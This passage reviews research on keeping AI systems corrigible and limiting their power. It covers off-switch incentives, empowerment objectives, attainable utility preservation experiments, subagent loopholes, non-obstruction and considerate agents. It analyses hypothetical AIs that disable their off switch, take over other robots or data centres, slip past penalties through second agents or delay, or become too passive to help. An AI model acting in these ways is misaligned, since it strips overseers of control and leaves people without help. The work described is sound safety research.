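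In the off-switch example, soft maximisation helps only a little. At βᵣ = 5 and ξ = η = 1, if disabling the switch raises the outcomes from 10 to 12, the AI disables it with odds of (12/10)⁵ ≈ 2.5 to 1, or 71% of the time. If disabling it lowers the outcomes from 10 to 8, the AI still does so 25% of the time. If the AI faced this second choice ten times at the same odds and couldn't reverse the disabling, the switch would have only a 6% chance of surviving. Randomness therefore protects people less well from a single permanent choice than from many small choices that average out.

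The objective's aversion to uncertainty does more to protect the off switch if the AI allows for the possibility that it is faulty. Suppose a faulty AI would leave the person with 1 outcome while it runs, plus the 2 she gets by switching it off. If a working AI that ran uninterrupted would give her 12 outcomes, an AI that maximised her expected bits would keep the switch only if it thought a fault at least 14% likely. With ξ = η = ρ = 1, the threshold is 1 in 41, or 2.4%, because the objective weighs the worst case more heavily. This is the best argument for the aversion to uncertainty, but the AI must still think a fault likely enough to meet the threshold.

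*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests building in such doubt by making the AI plan as if it might stop working or turn against human power at any step, so that people don't depend on it too much. Suppose the AI could take over a person's resources and give her 12 outcomes, but she would have only 1 if it then failed. If she keeps her resources, she has 8 either way. An AI that assumes it will never fail takes over. At γᵣ = 0.99, assuming a failure rate of only 1 in 2,000 steps is enough to make it leave her resources alone. The paper proposes a rate above 1 − γᵣ, which is 1 in 100 here.

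The designers would have to set these rates themselves, because an AI that estimated them from its own record might become confident enough to remove the switch.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose making corrigibility the AI's goal instead of hoping that it emerges. Their AI has a *principal*, the person or group it answers to, and its only goal is to empower the principal to understand, guide, change and control it. This is a narrower kind of empowerment than having many options in life. In the off-switch example, the AI would not value the 4 extra outcomes for their own sake, and it would leave the switch alone.

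Potham and Harms illustrate the idea with short cases intended as training material. The AI gets out of the way of a speeding car because a damaged AI is hard to correct. When the principal tells it to shut down, it does so without protest, though if it is halfway through painting a car, it may first ask whether to put the paint away. Self-preservation is still useful to this AI, but only until the principal decides otherwise.

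The cases on resources are harder to reconcile. In one, the principal asks for a video game and the AI starts investigating new computer designs so that it can think better. Potham and Harms reject this because the AI is reasoning too broadly. In another, the AI does research in its free time so that the principal can become rich and have more time to correct it. Potham and Harms approve of this because the work has little impact. The goal alone doesn't explain the different verdicts, since a more intelligent AI might also be easier to guide. An AI trained on such cases would have to learn a separate caution about gathering resources.

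A corrigible AI also obeys harmful orders. In one case, the principal tells it to kill a burglar. The AI warns that this can't be undone and suggests disabling him instead, but when the principal insists, it kills the burglar. Heitzig and Potham's objective would count the burglar's power along with everyone else's, which would give him some protection. Potham and Harms rely on outside safeguards, such as certifying and auditing principals and imposing technical limits on some actions.

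Having several principals again raises the question of whose power counts. If some members of the group tell the AI to stop listening to another member, it refuses unless everyone understands and agrees. But if one member orders it to shut down so he can change it, it alerts the others and then obeys him.

Potham and Harms hope that corrigibility reinforces itself, because an AI that is nearly corrigible would help its principal correct the remaining flaws. Their paper is a research agenda with no experiments. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed.

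A third approach keeps the original goal and changes how the AI evaluates its actions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) has the AI predict the reward for each action as if it could prevent any update to its goal without losing reward. The AI then picks the action with the highest predicted reward, without planning further ahead. If we treat switching off as an update, an AI that serves human empowerment would credit every action with the 12 outcomes of uninterrupted running, whether or not it disabled the switch. Disabling the switch would gain it nothing, so even a small loss of reward from doing so would be a reason to leave the switch alone. Hudson reports corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models that received such a goal in their prompt. Getting an AI to follow a goal in its prompt is easier than training it to keep that goal when it has a lot to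 gain by dropping it.

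## Can the AI's own power be held down by preserving attainable utility?

An AI that serves human empowerment has no reason to limit its own power unless that power reduces people's. Designers can build a limit into the AI's reward. *Attainable utility* is how well an agent could do at a given goal if it pursued it from its present state. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) penalise an AI for changing its own attainable utility on a set of auxiliary goals, a method they call attainable utility preservation (AUP).

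"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" assumes that designers will often get a reward function wrong at first. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, its designers can correct the reward and try again. But if it has broken an expensive machine, correcting the reward won't undo the damage. The robot should therefore remain able to do well at the right goal, even though nobody has specified that goal yet.

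### One step of the calculation

For taking action a in state s, an AUP agent receives

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the task, ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the AI's attainable utility on auxiliary goal i if it starts with action a. The sums run over all the auxiliary goals. The fraction is the total change in attainable utility, as a share of what the AI could attain after doing nothing, and λ sets the fraction's weight. Designers who trust R less should choose a larger λ.

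Suppose a robot has three auxiliary goals and λ is 0.5:

| Action | Task reward | Attainable utilities | Change | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10, 6, 4 | 0% | 0 |
| Drive straight ahead and break a machine | 1 | 10, 1, 3 | 30% | 0.85 |
| Drive around the machine | 0.95 | 10, 5.5, 3.5 | 5% | 0.925 |
| Take control of the other robots | 1.1 | 15, 10, 7 | 60% | 0.8 |

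The robot drives around the machine. If the penalty covered only losses, taking control of the other robots would keep its full value of 1.1 and be the best option.

Turner and colleagues penalise gains in attainable utility as well as losses, even though nobody minds if the AI gets better at the right goal. They do this to discourage the AI from avoiding shutdown. An AI that is off can't achieve anything, so avoiding shutdown raises its attainable utility compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't apply to that gain.

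The penalty also limits changes in the AI's POWER. Suppose the auxiliary goals are a large random sample from a distribution that treats all states alike. Because POWER is an average over goals, gains on some goals can cancel losses on others, but absolute changes don't cancel. The average absolute change in attainable utility is therefore at least γ²/(1 − γ) times the change in the POWER the AI can expect one step later. An AI can incur the penalty without changing its POWER, for example by moving closer to some goals and further from others. Turner and colleagues found that, at low values of γ, this led to large penalties for simply moving around.

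In 2016, Dario Amodei and co-authors considered penalising an AI for its own empowerment, reasoning that an agent with more control tends to cause larger side effects. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends too much on how designers encode the AI's actions. An AI that minimised its empowerment might also switch itself off, whereas attainable utility preservation (AUP) would penalise the resulting loss of attainable utility.

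### Auxiliary goals chosen at random

Each auxiliary goal in the first experiments assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. Five of these goals were enough to prevent side effects, even though they had nothing to do with what the designers wanted. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, and shutdown interferes with nearly every goal.

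Random auxiliary goals may work less well in large worlds. Suppose an AI can bring about any of 1,000 states, each goal assigns them independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and delays don't matter. If an action permanently removes half the states, the AI's average attainable utility falls from 1000/1001 to 500/501, or by about 0.1%. Doubling the number of states instead would raise it by 0.05%. The penalty for a large change in power would therefore be tiny unless λ were very large. If each auxiliary goal were to reach one particular state out of the 1,000, losing half of them would cut the average by 50%. The kind of goal matters as much here as it did for human POWER. Turner and colleagues suspect that when an AI sees only part of its world, a few auxiliary goals related to its task would work well.

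### Tests in five small worlds

The 2019 paper tests AUP in five grid worlds, each with a possible side effect. The AI could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a vase it had rescued back on a conveyor belt, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. The table shows which versions avoided the side effect:

| Version | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
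|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No planning ahead | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Penalty on losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Comparison with the starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Comparison with never having acted | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The last two worlds test the *baseline*, the situation the AI compares its actions with. If the baseline is the starting state, the AI has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause, so it blocks the pallet. If the baseline is the world as it would be if the AI had never acted, the AI collects its reward for rescuing the vase and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken in that world. Full AUP avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing from the present state.

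Handling the off switch also requires planning. In this world, the AI shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, and γ is 0.996. Its attainable utility is 250 if it disables the switch now, and 249 if it waits one step before disabling it. The penalty therefore reflects a difference of 1, although the real choice is between staying on and shutting down. Full AUP solves this by simulating several steps of inaction, by the end of which the AI is off. Turner and colleagues gave the AI a perfect model of its world for this simulation.

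Looking ahead by simulating inaction helps only if the opportunity expires during the simulated steps. Suppose an AI could take over a data centre in ten steps whenever it liked, and could attain almost nothing before then. Its attainable utility already includes what it could do after a takeover. Starting now instead of one step later raises this by only 0.4%, so the total penalty for the takeover is about 4% × λ, however powerful the AI becomes. Simulating nine steps of inaction changes nothing, because the AI could still take over afterwards. AUP can therefore stop an AI from seizing a brief opportunity but fail to stop it from using a lasting one. In his 2022 thesis, which includes the AUP experiments, Turner states that he doesn't present an approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

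### A larger world with one auxiliary goal

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid come alive or die depending on their neighbours. The AI earned rewards for creating or removing certain cells. Its side-effect score measured how much it had disturbed green cells, which did not count towards its task reward.

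This time a single auxiliary goal was enough. The AI first moved around at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward. The next table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | higher | 28% as many |
| Remove cells | about the same | about 75% as many |
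| Create cells among more green cells | lower | 63% as many |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% as many |

A cruder method, which penalized every cell that differed from its starting value, caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks but also earned less reward. In the last task, where the world changes by itself, it usually earned none. AUP is therefore most useful when a designer can't tell the AI to leave everything as it was.

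The SafeLife results show that AUP can reduce side effects without making an AI useless. They provide little evidence on whether AUP limits an AI's power, because SafeLife has no off switch and no people whose power the AI could take. The evidence on power comes mostly from one small grid world.

### Power held by a second agent

AUP measures what the AI itself could achieve, so an AI may be able to avoid the penalty by giving power to something else. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* that an AI can often build a second agent without incurring the penalty, and that this agent can then become very powerful.

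In the factory example, the robot could attain utilities of 10, 6 and 4 on its auxiliary goals after doing nothing. Suppose it instead builds a machine that takes over the factory and pursues the robot's task. The machine also helps or hinders the robot as needed to keep those attainable utilities at exactly 10, 6 and 4. The penalty is then zero, even though the machine controls the factory.

Turner replied by using the AI's own task as the auxiliary goal. If a second agent is going to do extremely well at that task, the AI's attainable utility on the task must be high too, whoever does the work. This solves Armstrong's example, but the problem of delay remains. If the AI could build the second agent at any time, its attainable utility on the task already includes that agent's help, so building it now raises that utility very little.

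### Too passive to help

A strong enough penalty stops an AI from doing anything useful. In the grid worlds, an episode ended when the AI reached its goal, after which it could attain none of its auxiliary goals. This counted as a 100% loss, so the reward for success was 1 minus the penalty weight λ, and an AI with λ above 1 never reached its goal. In SafeLife, the AI became more cautious when λ rose to 0.5, and at higher settings it stopped moving.

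Designers can start with a large λ and lower it until the AI does something useful. This is safe only if useful plans change the AI's power much less than dangerous ones do. That condition probably holds for a robot that carries boxes, but it is more doubtful for an AI that manages a company's computer systems, because the job requires a lot of access.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the AI is in use. It also replaces attainable utilities with arbitrary scoring functions, so the AI doesn't have to learn how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal. The adjustment uses conformal methods, statistical techniques that don't need detailed assumptions about the data, to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This suits mistakes that people can notice and survive, but even a low rate is little protection if a single undesirable outcome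 could be a permanent loss of control.

### The AI's options and the person's

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) and human empowerment both value open options, but AUP keeps the AI's options near a baseline, while an empowerment objective increases the person's options. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* criticises AUP for taking the AI's perspective instead of measuring what people can do.

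Protecting the AI's options also protects the person's when both depend on the same things. A robot that preserves its ability to use a machine leaves the machine intact for everyone. But suppose a robot locks seven of the eight doors in a corridor and keeps the key. It can unlock them at any time, so its attainable utility hardly changes, while the person's empowerment falls from 3 bits to 0. As Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli point out, AUP penalises easily reversible actions only lightly, and the robot can easily undo the locking even though the person can't.

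AUP discourages the robot from later giving her the only key. Without the key, the robot could no longer get through the doors by itself, and the penalty covers losses as well as gains. An AI that already has too much power therefore has a reason to keep it.

### Leaving nobody worse off

An alternative is to measure the *person's* attainable utility. Turner proposed a criterion of this kind in 2020 and called it non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if, for every goal P in the set,

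person's attainable utility on P with the AI on ≥ person's attainable utility on P with the AI off

Both sides depend on what the person would actually do if she had goal P, not on the best she could do, so the criterion covers manipulation. For example, if a shopping assistant gets her to buy blue shoes whatever she originally wanted, it obstructs every goal that another pair would have served better.

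Suppose a person can cook rice or pasta without an AI. If she turns the AI on, it chooses one dish to cook from rice, pasta and soup. Any choice obstructs someone. Soup is worse for anyone who prefers rice or pasta, and rice is worse for anyone who prefers pasta. If the AI instead cooks whatever she asks for, she can have any of the three, and nobody who knows what they want is worse off. An AI that doesn't know her goal can avoid obstructing her by letting her decide.

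Preserving a person's attainable utility for every goal in a set is stricter than maintaining her POWER, which is an average over goals. Suppose ten goals are equally likely, and an AI raises her attainable utility from 0.5 to 0.9 on nine of them but lowers it from 0.5 to 0 on the tenth. Her average rises to 0.81, even though the AI obstructs the tenth goal. If that goal is to torture somebody, the AI isn't wrong to obstruct it, so somebody still has to choose which goals to include in the set.

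The baseline is a problem here too, because non-obstruction only requires that people can still achieve what they could have achieved without the AI. If another AI would soon have ruined everything anyway, an AI that does the same damage leaves nobody worse off and passes the test. Non-obstruction also doesn't limit the AI's own power, which can be enormous as long as the requirement is met.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analyse non-obstruction alongside a form of corrigibility they call shutdown instructability. They prove that shutdown instructability leads to appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. In their model, an AI that remains non-obstructive across a wide enough range of human goals and behaviour must also obey instructions to shut down.

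### Agents that consider others

Non-obstruction is a test for an AI and not a way to train one. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, turn a similar idea into a reward. Their AI does its task, and then other agents use the same environment. When it finishes, it receives an extra reward for the state in which it leaves things:

total reward = α₁ × (AI's own reward) + α₂ × γ × F(final state)

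The simplest F is the value that others can expect from the final state onward, averaged over what they might want. Another version uses the lowest of these values, to guard against rare disasters. A third version ignores improvements. If a person's value is higher in the final state than at the start, it uses her starting value instead, so the AI loses reward by harming others but gains none by helping them.

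α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the AI gives to itself and to others. In one experiment, an AI takes ingredients from a shared fridge and can save time by leaving the door open, which ruins the rest of the food. Suppose closing the door takes the AI one step and saves the next cook 30. If α₁ is 1 and we ignore discounting, the AI closes the door whenever α₂ is above 1/30.

Alamdari and colleagues compared their method, which considers the next cook's abilities, with one in which the AI values future tasks as if it had to do them itself. The two methods behaved identically when the cook and the AI had the same abilities. When their abilities differed, the method that considered the cook's abilities sometimes prevented harm better. This supports the objection that an AI can't protect people's options just by protecting its own.

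The method requires information about what others are likely to want and how well they can get it. In most of the experiments, the AI had this information with certainty. The AI may also have an incentive never to finish, because that postpones the penalty for leaving things in a bad state. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen if rewards aren't discounted, the AI loses some reward at every step, and it has some way of finishing. The 2021 version of *Be Considerate* also describes a reward for agents that act at the same time. This reward gives the AI a reason to return a tool it has finished with, so that others don't have to wait.

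### A floor and a ceiling together

Considerate agents can gather power freely if doing so harms nobody, and AUP agents can disempower people if doing so leaves the agents' own options intact. Combining the two approaches seems natural. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), which trains an agent to take account of another's rewards, called them "likely complementary". But Turner and colleagues' experiments have no term for human power, and Heitzig and Potham's objective has no term for the AI's own power. Neither line of work has tested whether the combination solves the off-switch problem.

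An AUP penalty large enough to protect the off switch can also stop the AI from helping. In the earlier example, disabling the switch raised the person's options from 10 outcomes to 12, a gain of 0.26 bits. If there is a 1% chance that she will switch the AI off straight away, disabling the switch raises the AI's attainable utility by about 1%, so the AI leaves the switch alone only if λ is above 26. With that weight, any action that changes the AI's attainable utility by 5% carries a penalty of about 1.3 bits. The AI would therefore refuse to fetch a tool that doubled the person's options, a gain of 1 bit, if carrying it changed the AI's own abilities that much. The less likely she is to use the switch, the larger λ must be, and the less the AI will help with anything else.

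Designers could instead have the AI raise human empowerment as far as it can without increasing its own attainable utility by more than a hard limit of, say, 0.5%. It would then leave the switch alone however much the person stood to gain. The limit could apply only to gains, since the human term already discourages the AI from destroying things that people use. The AI could then give the person the key to the corridor. But it would refuse to clear a blocked hallway if the extra space also let it reach more places. A robot and a person who share a building gain many of their options together, so a limit on the AI's power will often prevent ordinary help. Like AUP, a hard limit would also fail to account for second agents and for power the AI could take at any time.

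Hudson's method may work better for the off switch alone, because it leaves the robot nothing to gain by disabling the switch, so no penalty is needed. But it doesn't address the robot that locks the doors and keeps the key, since the robot can do that without interfering with the switch.
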